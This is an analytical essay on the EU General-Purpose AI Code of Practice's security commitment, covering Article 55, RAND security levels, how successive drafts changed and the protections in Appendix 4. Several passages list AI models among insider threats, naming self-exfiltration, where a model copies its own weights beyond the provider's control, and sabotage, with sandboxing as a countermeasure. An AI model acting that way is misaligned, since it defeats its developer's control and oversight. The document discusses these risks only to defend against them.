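# Security commitments in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as co-regulation

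## The legal duty, the voluntary code and the idea of co-regulation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, have many different uses. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and sets out, among other things, how a company should protect them against theft, leaks and unauthorised access.

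Providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and place them on the EU market, can choose whether to sign the Code. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes it as "a non-binding document" that guides providers on how to meet their obligations. The obligations themselves are binding, so even a provider that refuses to sign has had to protect its most capable models since 2 August 2025.

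Signing the Code changes neither the legal duty nor who owes it. It might change how a company meets the duty and how the regulator treats the company in the meantime. Because the duty applies either way, the Code's effect is hard to measure. A company may sign because it already does everything in the text, and one that refuses may secure its models just as well.

### What a thief would take

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and anyone who copies the finished set can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into producing them, including the data, the computation and the improvements in method. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's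 GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model, which for that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

That loss falls on the company, so it has a commercial reason to guard its weights whatever the law requires. The public has a different reason to care. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computers, and it can't recall the copy. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

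The argument does not apply to models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because there is then no point in guarding particular copies. RAND leaves such models out.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribed staff and armed break-ins, and found real-world examples of the vast majority. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company can encrypt its main servers perfectly and still lose the weights through a forgotten second copy. The size of the weights does help the defender. They can run to terabytes, so a company can look for unusual outflows of data and block them.

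Know-how is harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the methods behind a model, which are held in source code, documents and people's memories. An employee could pass on some of these methods in a short conversation, so a company could lose much of its technical lead even if all its weights stayed secure.

### One sentence of law

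Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Article 55(1)(d) also requires them to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

That is the whole of the specific security duty. It does not list controls, set a test for providers to pass or describe the attacker they must keep out, so what it requires depends almost entirely on how "adequate" is interpreted.

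The Act's recitals, introductory passages that help courts and officials interpret the articles but create no duties of their own, add some detail. Recital 114 clarifies that the protection is due whether a provider offers the model by itself or inside a product. Recital 115 extends it, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", which matters because a thief can take a model while it is still in training or when only the company's own staff use it. The words "if appropriate" may, however, give providers room to argue that some stages need less protection. The dangers listed in the same recital include accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and the things to secure include weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

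The duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most powerful models, one with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten million billion billion elementary calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they will often know before training ends.

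A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, despite the computation used to train it, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, based on criteria such as the number of users. It can also change the threshold. Computation is a crude measure of how much harm a stolen copy could do, but a company can count it and a regulator can check the count.

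### Adequate against whom?

Security specialists usually ask which attackers a system can withstand. RAND based a five-level scale on that question, SL1 to SL5, which has since become the common vocabulary for protecting model weights. Its researchers interviewed more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and estimated how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each group. Then they assigned every defence to the lowest level at which the matching attack becomes realistic. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

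| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of protection added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and never on personal devices, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
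| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | Weights stored on a completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

SL3 adds protection against the company's own employees, whom RAND regards as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL4 adds protection against states, but it slows research because engineers lose some of their easy access to the weights. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would hold against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a company would probably need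 help from national security agencies to get there.

RAND's scale of security levels does not define "adequate" in Article 55. RAND presents the scale as information for security teams, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and does not say which level a given model needs. It also warned that new techniques would put existing attacks within reach of more people, so a level that was sufficient in 2024 may not stay sufficient. Under the Code, the signatory first chooses which attackers it will defend against, in a statement called the Security Goal. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers, can then question that choice.

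### What a signature is worth

Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator starts by assuming that it complies. The Commission had not yet requested such a standard when the Code took effect.

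Adherence to a code of practice is evidence of compliance but not conclusive evidence, and the AI Office still judges each case. Even this effect depended on an official assessment of the code. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, published their assessment on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. The European Commission sums up the result by calling the code "an adequate voluntary tool".

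A provider that does not sign the code must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. In principle this is an equal alternative, since a company with a good security programme of its own could document it and owe nothing further. In practice the Commission has attached advantages to signing. It has announced that it will place more trust in signatories and concentrate on whether they keep their commitments, and that it may count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information. Signing therefore makes a provider's treatment more predictable, but it does not give immunity. It also has a drawback, because the regulator can measure a signatory against a detailed text, while a non-signatory is held only to the general standard of "adequate" means. Companies can also sign individual chapters, but they lose the benefits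 for the chapters they leave out.

Recital 117 calls codes of practice "a central tool" for compliance, and the Act backed this one with a threat. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the text inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the supervision of the member states. Companies that stalled the drafting risked getting rules they had not helped to shape. The threat was real, but carrying it out would have been difficult, because the Commission would have had to write the rules itself and take them through a committee of national officials, with the duties about to start and the statutory deadline for a code, 2 May 2025, already missed. Once the AI Office had found the Code adequate, the condition for common rules no longer held. The Commission can still give the Code "general validity"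 across the Union. The Act does not specify the effect of doing so, but on one reading the Code would become the only accepted way to show compliance, for signatories and non-signatories alike.

### Rules that the regulated help to write

Lawyers call this kind of arrangement co-regulation. In a 2003 agreement on better law-making, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission defined it as a mechanism in which a legislative act sets objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or associations, with meeting them. The law also provides the sanction. In self-regulation, the parties adopt guidelines among themselves without a legislative act.

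Co-regulation entered the AI Act late and somewhat confusedly. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed codes of practice for general-purpose models in its negotiating position. The codes seem to go back to an informal paper of November 2023, in which France, Germany and Italy objected to "un-tested norms" for such models and asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". That phrase describes what the final Act contains quite well, although it looks like a contradiction. In earlier European examples, companies usually wrote their own codes of conduct, but the Commission appointed outside experts to draft this one. The experts could decide the wording without the companies' consent, though they still needed companies willing to sign the result.

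The usual argument for co-regulation is that companies understand their own technology and that detailed statutes on a fast-moving subject go out of date. Both points apply strongly to the security of AI models. The argument against co-regulation is that the people who know which protections are feasible work for the companies that would have to pay for them, so a regulator who depends on their knowledge cannot easily tell a technical objection from a commercial one.

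In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) gave the best-known account of how a regulator can cooperate with companies without being taken advantage of. They rejected both sides of an old debate over whether regulators should persuade or punish. Persuasion alone fails, they argued, because companies will exploit it whenever money is their main motive. Constant punishment also fails, because it is expensive and insults people who were trying to do the right thing, who may then organise resistance. Since the same manager can be motivated by money one day and by doing the right thing another, the regulator needs a strategy that works for both motives.

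Their proposal draws on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. A strategy that often does well in this game is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, retaliating as soon as the other side cheats, and forgiving as soon as it cooperates again. Ayres and Braithwaite built this strategy into an enforcement pyramid. At its broad base, the regulator persuades. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then escalates to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally loss of the licence. Most cases should stay at the base because everyone can see that harsher penalties are available.

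The intermediate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one. A regulator whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. A regulator with several graded sanctions can respond to each refusal proportionately. Graded sanctions also discourage delay. A company can rationally hold out even where compliance would be cheap, because negotiation postpones the cost and may reduce it, but this benefits the company only as long as holding out carries no rising penalty.

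The account of mixed motives rests on Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes, where he interviewed executives and watched inspections. The evidence is weaker for the central claim, that regulators with more severe sanctions can rely more on persuasion. In a study of ninety-six Australian agencies, one cluster had enormous powers but hardly used them, though Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. Regulators who have since tried to escalate step by step have often found it difficult.

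A second pyramid in the book applies to a whole industry, and runs from self-regulation at the bottom to detailed commands and automatic punishment at the top. The step above self-regulation is what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each company must write its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the authority steps in if the company does not enforce them. The Code partly resembles this. Each signatory writes a company-wide document, the Framework, on how it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and sends it to the AI Office, but the Framework does not need formal approval. Common rules from the Commission would have been a step further up.

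The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not investigate or fine until 2 August 2026, so for the first year it could only talk to providers. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that removing the top of the pyramid makes self-regulation less likely to work. Here the top was missing only until a published date, a case their theory does not quite cover.

Political scientists have studied the same problem from the companies' side. Scharpf (1994), in *Games Real Actors Could Play*, observed that modern societies are more coordinated than markets, communities and commands can plausibly explain. He attributed part of the difference to negotiation within a hierarchy. The parties bargain among themselves, but they bargain differently because they know that someone above them could decide the matter if they fail. This effect is known as the shadow of hierarchy.

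Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, examined how the threat of legislation affected voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. They found that the threat made companies willing to regulate themselves. But the agreement removed the reason for legislation, so the companies carried it out under a much weaker threat. How well they did so depended on whether they had market incentives to comply. In European intermodal freight, where containers move between ship, train and lorry, a sudden and apparently credible threat of legislation was even counterproductive for the industry's own scheme.

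As in Héritier and Eckert's account, the threat of common rules under the AI Act disappeared once the Code was ready, but here the duty in Article 55 and the prospect of fines remained. If Héritier and Eckert are right about the mechanism, effort should have slackened after August 2025 and picked up as August 2026 approached. Companies with commercial reasons to protect their model weights anyway would be an exception, and for security that exception could be very large.

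### What happened when Twitter left

The EU had already tried a voluntary code that was followed by a law. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the companies that signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, when no binding rules backed it. Signatories agreed a stronger version in June 2022, as the EU was completing the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The code was meant to become a recognised way of showing compliance with the Act.

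Twitter withdrew from the EU's disinformation code in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, warned publicly that its legal obligations would still begin that August. Twitter faced no immediate penalty for leaving. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, by then called X, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, more than two and a half years after the withdrawal. The fine concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. At that point the Commission was still investigating how X dealt with illegal content and manipulated information, the part of the case closest to the code.

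Breton was right that leaving the code did not end the duty. But a sanction can come long after a company leaves, and it may concern whatever the regulator can prove most easily. Companies can also reduce their commitments while remaining signatories. Before the code gained its formal status under the Digital Services Act in 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not take on the commitments on fact-checking.

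The AI case is also harder to check from outside. Researchers can count labelled posts or missing advertisements on a platform, but they cannot see who has access to a company's model weights, and a company that described its defences in full would help attackers. Evidence about security therefore comes mostly from the companies themselves, from regulators who keep it confidential, and from breaches.

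### What to expect if the theories hold

If the shadow of hierarchy works as its theorists describe, most large providers should have signed the Code, and done so close to the dates when the threat became concrete. Wide participation would fit the theory but would not prove much, because a company that already meets the text can sign with little change to its practices. Better evidence would be a protection in the Code that a company adopted after July 2025 and that neither its customers nor its own earlier policies required.

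Companies would also be expected to have used their place in the process to get a weaker text. This is the easiest expectation to check, because the successive drafts are public. Comparing them would show whether named levels of protection turned into general aims, or fixed requirements became a matter for the company's judgement. A softer draft is not always worse, though, because RAND's experts sincerely disagreed about which defences work against state attackers, and some early wording may have been wrong.

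The theory predicts that a provider would refuse to sign only if signing would harm it more than refusing would. Signing would be a heavy burden for a company far from meeting the Code. A company with a large European business would risk more by refusing, because it is more exposed to fines and to a hostile regulator. Outsiders cannot observe either harm very well, so the prediction is hard to test. A refusal might also have nothing to do with security, because the safety and security chapter covers much else and some companies object to European regulation on principle.

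Finally, the AI Office should move up the enforcement pyramid when persuasion fails. After 2 August 2026, it would start with informal talks, then send formal requests for information to providers that did not cooperate, and sanction only those that still refused. Ayres and Braithwaite would consider a low number of fines a success, provided that companies believed fines were possible. An office that never intended to fine anyone would have much the same record in its first months, so observers would have to distinguish the two by how the office responds when a provider gives it an unsatisfactory answer.

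## How the security measures were negotiated, from late 2024 to July 2025

The AI Office selected the Code's thirteen authors for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. They led four working groups as chairs and vice-chairs. The group on technical risk mitigation handled security. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs.

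According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, campaign groups and officials from the member states. They could attend working-group meetings and comment in writing. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336 respectively. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

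The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and stakeholders had two weeks to respond. A second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by mid-January, and a third on 11 March 2025, with comments due by the end of that month. The chairs then worked for more than three months without publishing another draft, and the final text appeared on 10 July.

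### From an open question to a RAND level

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) left almost everything about security to the companies. Each signatory would describe in its Framework how it protected the unreleased weights of its models and anything else a thief would need to train or use them. The protections had to be proportionate to the risk. The draft suggested that they "could entail" securing the weights in storage, in transit and in use, controlling access to them, conducting simulated attacks and accredited reviews, and screening for insider threats.

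The first draft did not specify which attackers to protect against or what level of protection to provide. The chairs asked, in a box of open questions, which security standards should apply at each level of risk and how these should differ from standards in other fields. They described the whole draft as light on detail, partly because time was short.

Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required signatories to prevent theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The draft encouraged but did not require signatories that expected state attackers to work towards SL4 or above.

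Below this, the draft listed 26 specific protections, introduced by the words "will include, but is not limited to". Some were ordinary office security, such as email filters and password rules. Others applied directly to the weights. A company would keep a registry of every device that held them and encrypt them to at least 256-bit strength, with the keys on a dedicated security chip. It would also adopt confidential computing, meaning hardware that shields the weights even while a processor is using them, "once available and practical". The draft proposed two targets of 100%, one for the interfaces to the weights and one for the copies of them. It printed the second target twice, once under an unrelated measure on disclosure, which suggests that it was written quickly.

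The chairs explained that respondents to the first draft had wanted more concrete measures. The chairs also said they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

### A minimum without a checklist

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the required security level but made the specific protections optional. Signatories would have to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", but the protections became "illustrative examples" joined by "or", so a company could have skipped any of them if it reached SL3 some other way. In a note on the changes, the chairs attributed this to feedback about how prescriptive the earlier measures were.

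The chairs had already made a good argument for regulating the outcome in December, when they wrote that a fixed set of safety measures could go out of date or even become counterproductive. But compliance is harder to check when a rule specifies an outcome. An inspector can establish fairly quickly whether a company keeps a registry of its weights, but must use judgement to decide whether its defences would stop a criminal syndicate.

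Some of the examples also became weaker. External security reviews and simulated attacks were now due only "as necessary to mitigate systemic risks", and the reviewers had to be independent but no longer accredited. The list no longer included a policy to protect staff who report security problems, although a separate commitment against retaliation remained. The chairs also removed a limit on how many people could bypass the hardened interfaces and access the weights directly. Removing this limit seems a real loss, because insiders are among the main threats SL3 is meant to address and a company can easily count the people who have access. No numerical targets remained anywhere in the Code.

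The third draft was stricter in other places. SL4 had previously only been encouraged, but now signatories "shall" work on and implement it if they reasonably foresee attacks by leading state-backed groups. The developer of one of the world's most capable models would have had trouble arguing that no such group was interested in that model. This may have been the most burdensome requirement in the security commitment, since SL4 slows down a company's own research.

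The chairs also added AI models to the list of possible insiders. Companies would have to guard against "self-exfiltration or sabotage" by a model, meaning that it copies its own weights out of the company or damages the company's work from within. One new example was running models in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can reach. The chairs also replaced a vague duty to audit access permissions regularly with an example that specified audits at least every six months.

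| Text | Attackers to withstand | RAND level | Specific protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None named | None | A few areas that protection "could entail" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | SL3, with SL4 encouraged against states | 26 that protection "will include" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The same, with AI models among the insiders | At least SL3 or equivalent, and SL4 if leading state-backed attacks are foreseeable | 25 "illustrative examples" |
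| Final text, July 2025 | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the signatory expects, as stated in its Security Goal | No fixed level | Depend on the Security Goal, within set areas |

The last row shows the largest change. For two drafts, every signatory had to meet the same RAND level. The final text still requires every Security Goal to cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects, but it does not fix how capable an attacker the defences must stop. The right measures "will depend on" the signatory's goal, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but they must still cover areas such as network access, unreleased weights and insiders.

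Templates for company frameworks changed in the same way. An early version of the *Safety and Security Framework*, a model document by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, called for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". The summary in the August 2025 version calls for measures "designed to protect against threat actors".

The chairs had explained their changes to the security text in the second and third drafts. In their statement at the front of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not connect either to the RAND level. One possible constraint is that RAND had said its scale was not a compliance regime, which makes the scale awkward to include in a document with legal effects.

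The number of companies could also explain why the chairs kept a common list of attackers but dropped the fixed level. They wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and that the Act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. A minimum suited to the few most advanced developers could be excessive for the rest.

### What companies had already promised

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft's safety and security section with what companies had already published. It covered the safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

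This makes it harder to claim that the draft was out of touch with the industry. But security was only one of the sixteen commitments examined, so the overall result does not mean that five companies had promised SL3. A relevant passage may also commit a company to much less than the corresponding measure does. Where only five companies had published anything comparable, they were a minority of the more than a dozen in the sample.

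The study is limited as evidence about security mainly because it relies on what companies publish. A company can publish a commitment to restrict access to its weights and carry it out badly, or have excellent controls that it prefers not to describe. Stelling and colleagues did not present their matches as a finding of legal compliance. If the matches reflect practice, signatories could have met a good part of the draft by doing what they had already said they would do.

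### Who influenced the text

Campaign groups objected to the process well before the final text. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory with the group LobbyControl, drew on lobby papers and interviews with participants. It described dedicated workshops for model providers, with fifteen US companies making up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to participants, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance, voted on one another's questions and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers then told them that only minor changes were still possible.

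Google, however, told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but providers also had separate access to the chairs, who listed the provider workshops among the features of the process. The workshops had a practical justification, since the chairs needed the companies' technical knowledge. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that some in civil society praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands a barrier.

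Another complaint was about the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. The consulting firms had ties to companies such as Microsoft and Google, and insiders said the firms helped to summarise the written comments. This work could have influenced what the drafters noticed, but nobody has traced a change in the security text to it.

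Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence that access weakened the text concerned subjects other than security. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of optional risks, and the drafters did so in the third draft. They also softened copyright duties to "reasonable efforts". The report said that obligations generally became encouragements between the second and third drafts. In the security text, this happened to the list of protections, but SL4 changed from an encouragement to a conditional obligation.

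Microsoft's two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) is the lobbying document that most closely matches the security text. In it, Microsoft called the draft's security expectations "overly prescriptive", singled out those for stored weights, and asked for "more risk-based and outcome-oriented security measures" that would distinguish between assets of different risk. Microsoft sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), an entry in the German lobby register. A month later, the third draft included both changes, presenting the protections as examples and allowing companies to give priority to the versions of a model that posed the greatest risk.

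Microsoft, at least, got what it asked for, but its request may not have caused the change. The chairs had 336 responses to the second draft, others may well have made the same request, and the chairs had favoured outcomes over fixed lists since December. Microsoft did not ask them to drop SL3, and they kept it in March.

The removal of SL3 is more troubling, mainly because it came after the last public draft, when outsiders could no longer compare a proposal with the comments on it. At the end of June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. In July, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final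 draft while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

If those accounts are right, the companies could have argued against a fixed level at the stage when it disappeared. They may have influenced its removal, but no one is known to have requested this in a lobby paper, and the parliamentarians' complaints were about public transparency and about risk assessment and mitigation in general. The text probably became more favourable to companies on this point, for reasons the chairs have not made public.

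An earlier letter from members of Parliament had accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Companies made nearly the opposite charge, that the drafts went beyond the Act. Neither charge fits the security provisions well. SL3 specified the "adequate" protection that Article 55 already required. Even Microsoft's arguments about scope concerned documentation, copyright and the testing of whole AI systems, and it objected to the security measures only for their detail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still called the final Code overly prescriptive and beyond the Act's scope, but Andrews reported that it acknowledged the safety and security measures had been streamlined.

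The chairs defended the chapter as "the best framework of its kind in the world". That may be true, since few such frameworks exist, but the claim is about the whole chapter, and the March version of the security commitment may still have been better. On SL3 at least, that version gave the AI Office a firmer standard to hold a company to.

The companies' ability to refuse to sign also affected the negotiation. The Commission could threaten to impose common rules, but a code that few companies signed would have embarrassed it. Meta's top lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

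A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati warned the Commission not to underuse its bargaining power, since it could make the Code, perhaps in a stricter version, the official measure of compliance even if the companies did not sign.

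## What the final text requires of signatories

The final safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has ten commitments, and the sixth deals with security. Signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. That phrase repeats Article 55, but Commitment 6 adds the aim of making the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable".

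Each signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable, within limits. For the main risks, its Framework must define tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the security measures needed at each tier. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) pointed out that a company that fixes its criteria in advance cannot simply adjust them when it wants to launch a model. A signatory can still amend its Framework, but it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

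If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with them. Poor security is therefore, on paper, a reason to delay a launch.

### Which attackers a company must withstand

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory must set a Security Goal that covers "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

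The chapter's glossary, rather than the measure itself, specifies how capable an outside attacker every signatory must withstand. It describes a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. RAND uses almost the same words, with dollars instead of euros, for the criminal groups that SL3 should stop, and it puts insiders in the same category. So although the drafters removed SL3 from the text, they kept the attackers that define it. The measure does not mention a RAND level or specify how strong the attackers are, so a reader comparing only the measures would miss this.

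The glossary's definition of insiders covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, senior researchers, senior management and accidental leaks. Like the third draft, it also covers AI models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts a model as self-exfiltrating if it copies itself or enables its own redeployment or continued operation outside the provider's control.

The security provisions never name states as attackers. A signatory has to include them only if they are among the "other expected threat actors".

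### Meeting the goal

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to meet their Security Goal with appropriate protections, "including" those in Appendix 4. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. A signatory that implements every protection in the appendix therefore still fails to meet its commitment if the ten professional attackers described in the glossary could obtain the model's weights.

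Appendix 4 contains 25 objectives, each with a default measure for achieving it. For example, the default measure for reducing the risk of malware and the malicious use of portable devices is a policy on removable media. A signatory may replace a default, perhaps because its infrastructure is unusual, but the alternative must achieve the same objective, and the signatory must justify it to the AI Office. This is stricter than many corporate governance codes, which let a company depart from a rule as long as it explains why. It is also stricter than the Code's third draft, which offered the protections only as examples.

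Signatories may introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense because a model early in training may be worth little to a thief. The danger is that a company will start building the protection a model needs only after tests show that the model is dangerous. Because the Security Goal must take expected capabilities into account, a signatory should not be able to defend such a delay. In its advice on protecting algorithmic insights, RAND says that companies that may eventually need the highest security levels should start planning now for physical infrastructure, staff vetting and supply-chain checks, even if full implementation is years away.

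The commitment lasts until the signatory publishes the model's weights for download or securely deletes them. A signatory that withdraws a model from sale but keeps its weights must still protect them.

### The protections in Appendix 4

The first four objectives concern the company's general security. The default measures include multifactor authentication, strong passwords, a guest network separate from the work network, email filters and regular software updates. Devices must identify themselves before joining the network, and under a "zero trust" design nobody gets access merely by being inside it. Most of this is ordinary good practice for any company with secrets, but it still matters, since RAND advises companies to deal first with the most common routes of attack, such as email and passwords.

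Six objectives protect weights that the company has not released. The company keeps a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, and sets up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. The register matters because a company cannot protect copies it has lost track of. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

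Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit. The default is at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a dedicated chip (a Trusted Platform Module). But a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Under the Code, the company therefore decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents. It also uses confidential computing, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read the weights in use. The company can check that the hardware is genuine and running the approved software before sending it the weights or keys. The last objective in this group limits data centre access to staff who need to be there and requires regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices.

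Engineers and programs still need to use the weights, which they do through software interfaces. Under the next four objectives, the company authorises only the people and programs that need access, and checks the list at least every six months. It reviews the interface code for flaws and hardens the interfaces, for instance by limiting how much data they can send out. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to copy two terabytes of weights through one interface.

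The company also has to limit how many people can bypass the hardened interfaces. The third draft omitted this protection, and its return is an improvement, although the final text sets no maximum.

Four objectives deal with insiders. The company runs background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it, and trains staff to recognise and report insider threats. It runs models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out, and checks training data for signs of tampering. The sandbox may be the hardest of these to maintain, because a company that uses a model to write its own software has to give the model access to internal systems, and every permission weakens the sandbox. In its report on algorithmic insights, RAND noted that security staff at leading AI companies were increasingly concerned about internal tools such as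 coding assistants, which can reveal information to people not authorised to see it.

The remaining seven objectives are about checking that the protections work and responding when they fail. The default measures are:

- independent outside security reviews
- red-teaming, in which specialists simulate an attack
- bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws
- periodic integrity tests of staff
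- a secure channel through which outsiders can report problems
- software on all networks and devices that detects suspicious activity
- a security team that monitors the alerts and handles breaches

### How much "as appropriate" takes away

Five of the 25 default measures contain the words "as appropriate": encryption, confidential computing, outside reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. The encryption wording is particularly awkward because the weights must be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate".

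The glossary limits signatories' freedom by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. One of the chapter's recitals adds that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. The weak point is the definition of best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as best. If the leading companies all went without a certain protection, a signatory could cite the others as evidence that omitting it was normal.

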